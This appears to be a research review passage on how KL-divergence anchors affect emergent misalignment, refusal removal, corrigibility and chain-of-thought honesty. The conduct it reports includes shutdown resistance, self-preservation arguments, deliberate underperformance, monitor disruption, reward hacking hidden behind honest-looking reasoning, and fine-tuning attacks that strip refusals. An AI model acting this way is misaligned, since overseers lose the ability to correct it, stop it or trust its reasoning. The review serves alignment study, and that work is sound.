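Adding such examples to the training data penalizes broad misalignment. A model that gives bad legal advice and also turns hostile elsewhere has a high loss on the added examples, while a model whose only fault is bad legal advice does not. The KL penalty on the training examples cannot distinguish these models, because it penalizes any change to the model's answers there, whether the change is bad advice, a new meaning for the plus sign or a new format.

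Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them produced more incoherent answers, so the final version leaves refusals out. Adding random examples also reduced misalignment, but answers became less coherent as more were added. With 20% random examples added to the legal data, 33% of the smaller model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 13% for selected examples. The misaligned models that supplied the scores had been trained on the other three subjects, so it is more plausible that the selection would work on a customer's unfamiliar data.

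Kaczér and colleagues also tried random prompts with answers from the original aligned model. With 5% added, the larger model gave misaligned answers to 3.75% of general questions after legal training, close to the 4.01% for selected data, and fewer of its answers were incoherent (1.67% against 6.64%). This kind of data amounts to a KL anchor in another form. If the answers come from the reference model q, the average loss on them is

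average of −log p = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ p).

The entropy does not depend on the model being trained, so minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL from the reference model on the added prompts. The method's success is therefore stronger evidence against anchoring the model on the examples it is supposed to learn from than against KL anchors in general.

Defences that add good data can make a model look safe on standard questions while some contexts still trigger broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this both when bad examples were diluted with harmless ones and when the model was later fine-tuned on good data. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. The paper did not test a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether an anchor leaves fewer hidden triggers.

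### Why training prefers the general solution

Soligo and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally. They fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Without a penalty, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then added a penalty for moving away from the original chat model on advice in other fields, such as finance. With the penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

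Mixing in good advice from other fields worked much less well. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one example in six was bad. The rate of broad misalignment reached zero only with twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

To see why ordinary training produces the general solution, the researchers compared the two solutions in three forms: a single vector added to one layer's activations, a smaller LoRA adapter (a set of added weights), and a larger one. They measured efficiency by scaling each solution up or down and recording its loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution, which makes the model broadly harmful, predicted the bad medical advice better, reaching a lower loss and usually at a smaller size.

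One hypothesized reason is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and some are ambiguous. A question about jaw pain, for example, might count as dental. If the model assigns 95% probability to bad advice on such a question and 5% to good advice, its loss is about 0.05 nats when the training answer is bad. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this loss.

For stability, they disturbed each solution x with a perpendicular direction y,

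x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

and measured how quickly the training loss rose as ε grew. If y is as long as x, this turns the solution in a random direction without changing its size. The narrow solution deteriorated faster in all three forms. They also removed the KL penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training on the same medical data. The models drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. A developer who anchors one round of fine-tuning and then leaves the penalty out of the next, on similar data, could therefore lose the protection.

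With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first, but scaling up their added weights brought out misalignment. They had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling revealed no misalignment. A lack of misaligned answers to ordinary test questions is therefore not enough to show that β was high enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule, without an anchor, could improve alignment when Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on risky financial advice. They found no schedule that gave meaningfully better alignment at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their runs across models and datasets, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Both results fit the view that the loss on such data favours broad misalignment, and that avoiding it requires some added pressure.

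### KL applied only to alignment data

Soligo and colleagues could anchor the model on many kinds of advice, but a developer may have only a few examples of the behaviour worth protecting. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned on the task data and applied the KL penalty only to a small set of alignment data, using the model before fine-tuning as the reference. They compared this method with six others, including mixing the alignment data into training, DPO on aligned and misaligned answers, keeping internal activations close to those of the original model, and removing the part of each task update that pointed along the alignment gradient.

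In the medical experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give harmful medical advice, and the alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. For every method, the strength settings that better preserved alignment on general questions taught the task less well, as measured by the rate of bad medical advice. At a given level of task learning, the KL penalty and DPO preserved more general alignment than the other methods. Simply mixing in the alignment data slightly lowered general alignment, and giving those data more weight improved alignment only by weakening task learning. Repeated runs gave similar results, and training longer with the KL penalty reduced the trade-off further.

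The second experiment used no harmful data. Azarbal and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the training responses always agreed with it. The model improved at this task and at related arithmetic, but also became more sycophantic. It confirmed false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it gave the right answer if asked directly.

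The alignment data here showed the assistant correcting users about capital cities. A KL penalty on these data looked promising, as did keeping the internal activations close, though the method that removed part of each update reached the best single point. The error bars were wide even with six random seeds, so this experiment is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The subject of the alignment data also mattered, since only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic.

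A toy experiment shows the same coverage problem. Researchers taught a Gemma model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then retrained it with the colours reversed for words about positive emotions. The model forgot the original rule for every other category. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the rule for that word but rarely for the rest of its category. With five words from one category, the recovery began to spread to other categories, and the rule recovered most slowly for words for negative emotions. The experiment mixed in data instead of using KL, but it suggests that a KL anchor on a few prompts may also protect mainly the model's behaviour on similar prompts.

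In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) were much less favourable to KL. Across nine experiments, a KL penalty on neutral conversations did worst overall of the four existing methods they tested, even when they picked the best of three weights (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) for each experiment. They argue that tests like the medical one make the penalty look better than it is. If the only goal is to teach the model to give bad medical advice, any method that stops it from generalising looks good. In practice, a developer usually wants some of what the model learns to carry over to new prompts.

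Their own tests therefore pair a wanted trait with an unwanted one, both of which can spread beyond the training topic. One test trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal was a model that answers in French on any subject without becoming misaligned. A penalty for changing how the model responds in neutral conversations hinders both traits. The confidence intervals were wide, and results varied considerably between experiments.

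The two verdicts are easier to reconcile if we consider which answers the fine-tuning is meant to change. Training a model to find divisors need not change its answers about capital cities, so an anchor on those answers interferes little with learning the task. Training it to write in French should change every answer, including the anchored ones, so the anchor opposes the training. An anchor on separate data is therefore most useful when the new skill and the protected behaviour concern different prompts.

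### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Most fine-tuning data contain nothing obviously harmful, but alignment can still drift. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, and measured fifteen aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. Supervised fine-tuning changed these scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while reinforcement learning with a weak anchor (β = 0.005) changed them by 1.5 points.

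They added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on two of the models, each with about 3 billion parameters, and varied its strength. The penalty measured divergence from the instruction-tuned starting model. The table covers 112 detailed measures and counts a measure as shifted if its change was statistically clear.

| Anchor strength | Average change in score | Measures that shifted |
|---|---|---|
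| β = 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| β = 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| β = 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

A stronger anchor kept the models closer to their starting behaviour, both good and bad. Across all four models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved about as many scores as it worsened, and the anchor tended to undo the improvements as well as the declines. Each setting had only one run, so the overall trend is more reliable than any individual score.

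The model drifted much less under reinforcement learning, which agrees with the earlier finding that training on a model's own answers usually causes less forgetting than training on outside examples. The KL anchor is unlikely to be the main reason for the smaller drift, because reinforcement learning used a β one hundredth the size of the largest in the table.

Stopping training early can limit drift with less compute, but the evidence on it is mixed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned their task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Results from Elcock and colleagues are less encouraging for ordinary drift. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score fell by 11.8 points overall, and 7.4 of those points were lost by the first checkpoint. Early stopping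 may therefore prevent the most severe failures but still allow much of the ordinary drift.

### Training away refusals

Sometimes developers remove a safety behaviour on purpose. Researchers who test whether a model could help with a cyberattack need it to try, so they train "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. A strong KL anchor to the safety-trained model would preserve the refusals this training is meant to remove. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined what else changes when fine-tuning removes the refusals.

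Among existing helpful-only models, a version of Qwen3-32B called Jinx was often severely misaligned, recommending crimes and expressing a wish for world domination. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, mostly by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions. Most of the models tested were also sycophantic toward users who expressed delusions, supporting them in their beliefs. Removing the models' tendency to refuse seems to have also made them less likely to disagree with users.

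The developers of these models have not published their training methods, so the researchers also fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models themselves, on mathematics problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally increased as training went on. When they replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, compliance with harmful requests stayed low and they saw no severe misalignment. The compliance data therefore appear to be responsible, rather than fine-tuning itself. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) also links removing a narrow behaviour to broader misalignment.

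The same training often produced more misalignment in a raw base model than in one already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Earlier safety training thus seems to leave some protection even after the refusals have gone. These experiments did not vary a KL anchor, so they cannot show how much of that protection an anchor would keep.

Adding training on a written description of the intended character helped with most of the faults. The models complied with harmful requests but were less misaligned elsewhere, and they refused again when a system prompt told them to. They still often validated delusions. Versions also trained on synthetic documents about that character more often deliberately underperformed on an arithmetic test when doing well would have conflicted with a goal they had been given.

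## Corrigibility and human oversight

A strong KL anchor can stop reward from pushing a model towards resisting human control, but only if the reference model already accepts that control. No published experiment appears to have varied the KL coefficient β and measured whether the model accepts shutdown or correction. The arguments for and against anchoring therefore rest on theory and on experiments that measured related behaviour.

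### The case for a strong anchor

An agent gets no more reward from a task once someone shuts it down, so a reward for finishing tasks can favour resisting shutdown. If this fault is already rare in the reference model, a strong enough KL anchor can keep it rare. Suppose the reference model carries on in one answer out of 10,000 when a developer tells it to stop, and carrying on gets 1 more reward than stopping. At the optimum, the trained model carries on in 0.07% of answers at β = 0.5, 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1.

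KL suits this purpose better than some other measures of distance. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares it with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. The paper proves that under a limit on total variation, training raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected reward, even if the reference model is perfectly trustworthy. If the highest-reward action is disastrous and the reference model never takes it, a limit of 0.05 still lets the trained model take it about 5% of the time. A KL penalty rules that action out, because the divergence would be infinite.

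Early evidence also suggested that reward training can increase resistance to shutdown. Perez and colleagues' 2022 questionnaires measured sycophancy and also asked models about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports their finding that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often preferred to avoid shutdown. An anchor would have limited that change. But the preferences a model states may not match what it does when someone tries to stop it.

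### What a base model learns about machines

One argument against relying on a base model is that its training text includes stories about machines that resist their makers and technical discussion of how AI might misbehave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one that offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

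The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of scenarios, so the second set is the better test of whether the effect generalises.

| Pretraining text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
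| About 1% documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 45% in the first row is close to the 50% that a model choosing at random would score, so it shows that this base model had little inclination to behave well, not that it had a strong inclination to misbehave. The differences between rows show that pretraining text matters, and that adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones.

Part of the effect survived post-training. Both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and were tested with a system prompt requesting good behaviour. The model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples. Tice and colleagues did not vary β. Their scores combine shutdown with deception, power-seeking and other subjects, so the scores do not show how often the models accepted shutdown.

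Suppose the pooled rates in the first column applied to shutdown. If accepting and resisting shutdown earned the same reward, the optimal policy would resist 45% of the time with the ordinary base model as the reference and 9% with the better one, whatever the anchor strength. For the policy to accept shutdown 99% of the time, the reward for accepting would have to exceed the reward for resisting by 4.4β with the ordinary base model and by 2.3β with the better one. These figures assume that the training prompts include shutdown, because the KL penalty applies only to those prompts.

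### Why acceptance has to be trained

A model that behaves well on ordinary tasks may still resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) explains that almost any goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it, so an agent with a partly learned goal has a reason to resist further training.

Simple changes to the reward can backfire. Hudson describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. Penalising refusal makes the best policy take a detour to stop requests from arriving, and rewarding acceptance makes it take a detour to trigger them.

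Hudson's solution gives the agent the reward it could expect from refusing requests, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 to an agent that refuses requests and 6 to one that accepts them, and the detour is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the direct route is worth 10.1 with acceptance and 10 with refusal, while the detour is worth at most 9.1. The agent then takes the direct route and accepts any request. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the change does not reduce performance. The method worked in small grid worlds, but Hudson has tried it on language models only through prompts.

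The proofs assume an agent that maximises its reward, and a KL anchor would weaken the effect of the bonus for accepting correction. At the optimum, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds that the agent accepts correction by about 150 at β = 0.02, but only by 1.1 at β = 1. If the reference model usually refuses correction, such a small bonus would have little effect under a strong anchor.

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) argue that developers should make acceptance of correction a model's only goal. Under their proposal, a model would be helpful or honest with others because the people in charge of it had asked it to be. They set out a research agenda and report no experiments. They warn that pretrained models associate the word "corrigibility" with distracting ideas, such as balancing the concerns of many parties, so they suggest training with an invented word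 instead.

Training can also produce the opposite disposition. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the trained model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It argued for keeping itself running, and a judge scored those arguments 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone. A KL anchor to this model would preserve its tendency to make such arguments.

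### An imitator can differ from the person it imitates

Cohen and colleagues raise a different objection. A small KL divergence from the base model does not guarantee that a model is also close to the people whose text trained the base model. This objection applies even if those people would never resist control.

Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, and a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 1%. The KL from the person to the imitator is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A trained model that takes the action half the time has a KL of 1.6 nats to the imitator but an infinite KL to the person.

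The mismatch comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalises the imitator heavily for missing things people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to things they never do. The anchor then allows behaviour to the extent that the imitator gives it probability, even if no person would behave that way. Where the imitator is unsure what a person would do, reinforcement learning can favour whichever of the imitator's guesses earns the most reward.

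### The theorem on unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator gives the anchor little power in new situations. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the human's actions. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simple programs count for more, and it updates the weights as it sees more actions. The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before, such as the first message in a new language. The proof has four steps:

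1. Take any program that predicts the human's actions. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The second version needs some extra code to recognise the event, define the reward and search for the policy. Call the length of this code Δ bits. The second version's starting weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.
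3. Before the event, both versions make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight to programs that switch. An agent that switches moves at most log(2^Δ), or 0.69·Δ nats, away from the imitator over the rest of its life.

If the extra code takes 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, that is a one-time penalty of 6.9 points of reward. For an agent with 1,000 tasks remaining, each worth up to 1 point, the switch yields a net gain if it raises the average reward by more than 0.007. At β = 10, it has to raise the average by more than 0.69. A strong enough anchor can therefore still prevent the switch, but the required strength grows with the number of remaining tasks.

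More human data hardly helps. As more simple events occur in the data, the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

To conclude that the new policy is harmful, Cohen and colleagues add two assumptions to the theorem, that an agent can secure nearly maximal reward only by overriding human control and that it is clever enough to see this. The theorem also treats the agent's life as one long episode, so the agent is penalized only once for switching to the new policy. Ordinary language-model training applies the KL penalty to each answer separately, so a model that switched on every prompt would be penalized every time. Agents that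 work for days on a single task come closer to the theorem's conditions.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mistral's base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

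Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a β that worked. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. They instead built a limit into the network that capped the KL for the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained four teachers at 10 nats and three at 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

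The teachers learned to produce empty turns. An empty teacher turn tended to lead to an empty student turn, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The first empty turns used up much of the KL budget, but once the transcript contained a few, more were likely under the base model, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty turns, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for that switch, and the teacher kept producing empty turns less reliably.

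GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in 82.3% of pairs, so the tighter limit reduced the harm but did not prevent it.

A KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model is enough for a trained model to always show a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. At 20 nats, the behaviour can be as rare as once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them, though they did not measure its distance from human teachers.

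In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20, although the KL per token was lower. A model's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low.

Staying silent is very different from resisting shutdown, and the experiment did not test the theorem's requirement that policies with nearly maximal reward be simple. It does show that reinforcement learning can find simple behaviour that people rarely show but that adds little KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why over-optimisation occurs even at moderate KL.

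### An imitator that asks for help

They propose anchoring to a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible predictors of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one of two remaining predictors gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The cautious imitator then gives A 0.7 and B 0.1, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

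If the set includes a correct model of the human, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. The KL from the trained model to the imitator is then at least as large as the KL to the human, so keeping the KL to the imitator below 10 nats also keeps the KL to the human below 10 nats. The trained model therefore can't take an action the human would never take. Keeping more predictors makes the set more likely to include the correct one, but also makes requests for help more frequent. The requests become rarer with experience, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite.

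Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, or a close enough approximation, for a real language model. Comparing several models might be a first step, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that an agent kept close to human behaviour may perform well below the best possible level. The negative theorem has a practical weakness too, because no real model is an ideal imitator that considers every program.

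### Honest-looking reasoning and hacked answers

Developers can also oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a KL penalty can make this reasoning misleading. They were repeating an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack their coding tests became broadly misaligned.

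In one study, OLMo and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters were trained on very difficult programming problems. The prompt described known flaws in the tests and asked the model not to exploit them. The reference for the KL penalty was the starting model, which already had instruction training. The penalty's weight, β, ranged from 0 to 0.02. Models learned to hack the tests at most of the values tried, and a smaller β made them learn faster.

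With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model often described a genuine attempt at the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a hack. Without a penalty, its reasoning mentioned the hack more often. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (June 2026), UK AISI found the same difference across three random seeds. Qwen-2.5-32B's reasoning failed to match its answer about 70% of the time without a penalty and nearly 100% of the time with one, so removing the penalty did not make its reasoning reliable.

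The exact solution suggests how an anchor could do this. The reward depends almost entirely on the final program, so among answers that end in the same hack, the optimal policy keeps each kind of reasoning as common as it was in the reference model. Suppose the reference model reasons honestly about the problem in 99.9% of answers, and one in a thousand of these still ends in a hack. In the other 0.1%, it reasons about the hack and uses it half the time. Two-thirds of its hacks then follow honest-looking reasoning. The trained model has the same fraction at every β above zero, even if it now hacks every time.

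A KL penalty on the program alone should favour reasoning that mentions the hack. In the same example, hacking adds 6.9 nats to the KL term after honest reasoning but only 0.7 nats after reasoning about the hack. At β = 0.02, that difference changes the reward by only 0.12 points, while passing the tests earns 4. In the follow-up, limiting the penalty to the program roughly halved the rate of misleading reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 points whenever a judge found a mismatch between the reasoning and the program removed nearly all of it, but UK AISI warns that a model might learn to satisfy the judge without reasoning more honestly.

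The anchored models showed less misalignment on other tests. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from two runs with the same style of prompt. "Monitor disruption" tests whether a model undermines a system meant to oversee it, so it is the closest published measure of how β affects oversight.

| Anchor strength | Overall misalignment | Monitor disruption | Framing a colleague |
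|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 8.6% | 27% | 24% |
| β = 0.1 | 4.4% | 10% | 16% |

These are single runs, and Golechha and colleagues tested checkpoints they had picked by hand from just after hacking peaked. The smallest OLMo model showed no benefit from the anchor, with an overall score of 4.0% at β = 0 and 4.3% at β = 0.02. The researchers later said that this model had not learned to hack at β = 0, so its scores are a poor test of whether an anchor limits the effects of hacking.

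In the follow-up, models whose reasoning openly described their hacks had about three times the misalignment rate of models whose reasoning concealed them. This was also true of a model trained with both the KL penalty and the penalty for mismatched reasoning, which suggests that the honesty of the reasoning matters more than the anchor. Reasoning openly about cheating may teach a model a more general habit of misbehaving, while hacking without reasoning about it may teach only a specific trick. The misalignment tests may also miss bad intentions that a model does not write down.

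The result may not carry over to the largest models. The experiments used three simple hacks that worked on every problem, and many developers now train without a KL penalty. But the penalty caused the effect even at β = 0.02, where the KL term made up only 2 to 3% of the loss. UK AISI argues that companies that say they do not train on their models' reasoning should also disclose any KL penalty applied to that reasoning.

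### Shutdown tests on current models

Newer tests measure what models do during a task rather than what they say they would prefer. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites resistance rates of up to 97% in these experiments, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, however, that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

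*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests at different points in recorded software tasks and developer conversations, in 63,000 trials across seven models. Each model could check a signature to confirm that a request came from its trusted operator. Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in the developer conversations.

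Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test with no way to check requests, and another with a false request hidden in the data a model read while working. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Model | Ignored request, signature check available | Ignored request, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
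| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may be caution about who sent the request. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of requests to stop that it could not verify but none that it could, and it stopped for only one false request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests but also stopped for most false ones. Only the people responsible for a model should be able to stop it, so a model that stops for anyone is not a good reference for an anchor either.

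In the developer conversations, 61% of the responses that failed to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Some models responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Rewarding models for completing tasks might teach them to respond this way.

The test covers only goals the model received in its instructions, and it cannot detect a model that tries to prevent a request from being sent. The low rates for several leading models show that post-trained models can accept shutdown, but not whether an anchor helped, because Biyani and colleagues did not test raw base models or vary β. Measuring the anchor's effect would require training copies of one model at several values of β, with the same reference and reward, and sending each copy both genuine and false requests. Without the false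 requests, a copy that had learned to stop for everyone would get a perfect score.

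## Anchors that hold some behaviours and release others

A single β applies the same penalty per nat to every change in the model's answers, whether the change removes a refusal or adds a skill. A selective anchor penalizes divergence more where the reference model is worth copying. The penalty on agreeing answers, the safety reminder given to the reference model, the KL term on alignment data and the imitator that asks for help are all selective. Other methods vary the anchor by token or by prompt, measure distance differently, or change the reference model.

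### Holding the first few tokens

The KL for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so each position t can have its own weight:

expected reward − Σ β_t · KL_t.

This helps only if the behaviour worth keeping sits at particular positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. The KL between chat models and their base versions, measured along harmful answers, was much higher at those tokens than later. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Such an opening prevented most harmful answers even in the raw base model. It answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully on its own, but only 2.1% when its answer was prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot".

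Reinforcement learning puts little pressure on tokens after the first few. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training cannot penalise what would follow one. When an attacker wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the first tokens, and raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

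Qi and colleagues therefore hold the opening tokens during later fine-tuning, with the safety-trained chat model as the reference. Their loss is

−Σ (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( p_t/q_t ) ),

where p_t and q_t are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the training token at position t. The gradient is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning multiplied by

2 / ( 1 + (p_t/q_t)^β_t ),

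which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the reference model. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as probable, the factor is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 after that.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first three datasets are attacks, and the last three are ordinary tasks.

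| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| "Absolutely obedient" identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
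| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The cost was small except in mathematics, where Llama lost 4.3 points. A Gemma model lost nothing on the same task.

The method did much worse in a harder test two years later, in which the model learned no mathematics and still lost most of its safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. With Qi and colleagues' loss, the model gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests in HarmBench. Its mathematics accuracy was 55.95%, slightly below its accuracy before training, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.65%.

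Wang and colleagues select tokens by what they are instead of where they stand. They subtract the base model's probability for each token from the chat model's, average the difference over answers to harmful questions, and keep the 50 tokens that safety training raised most, such as "cannot", "I" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens in the raw base model cut successful attacks from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had no such effect. Their method, PACT, then minimises

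supervised loss + λ · KL( q_S ‖ p_S ),

where q_S and p_S are the reference and trained models' distributions restricted to those 50 tokens, and q_S gives extra weight to the tokens that safety training raised most.

PACT also changes the reference. On a harmful training example, the reference model is given the harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, which can make it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the reference model's predictions based on the answer so far, without the request. The next table shows the results of adding PACT's parts one at a time, for a model trained to classify news stories on data that included 10% harmful examples.

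| Penalty | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| KL on the 50 tokens only | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| With extra weight on the most important | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| With the mixed reference | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| With the mixing reduced later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Repairing the reference accounts for 41 points of the improvement, and choosing the tokens for only 4. The KL penalty on all tokens also caused almost no loss of accuracy at the strength tested, so a larger weight might have narrowed its gap with PACT. Wang and colleagues measured task accuracy and harmful answers but not over-refusal, which matters for a method that keeps the probability of words like "cannot" from falling.

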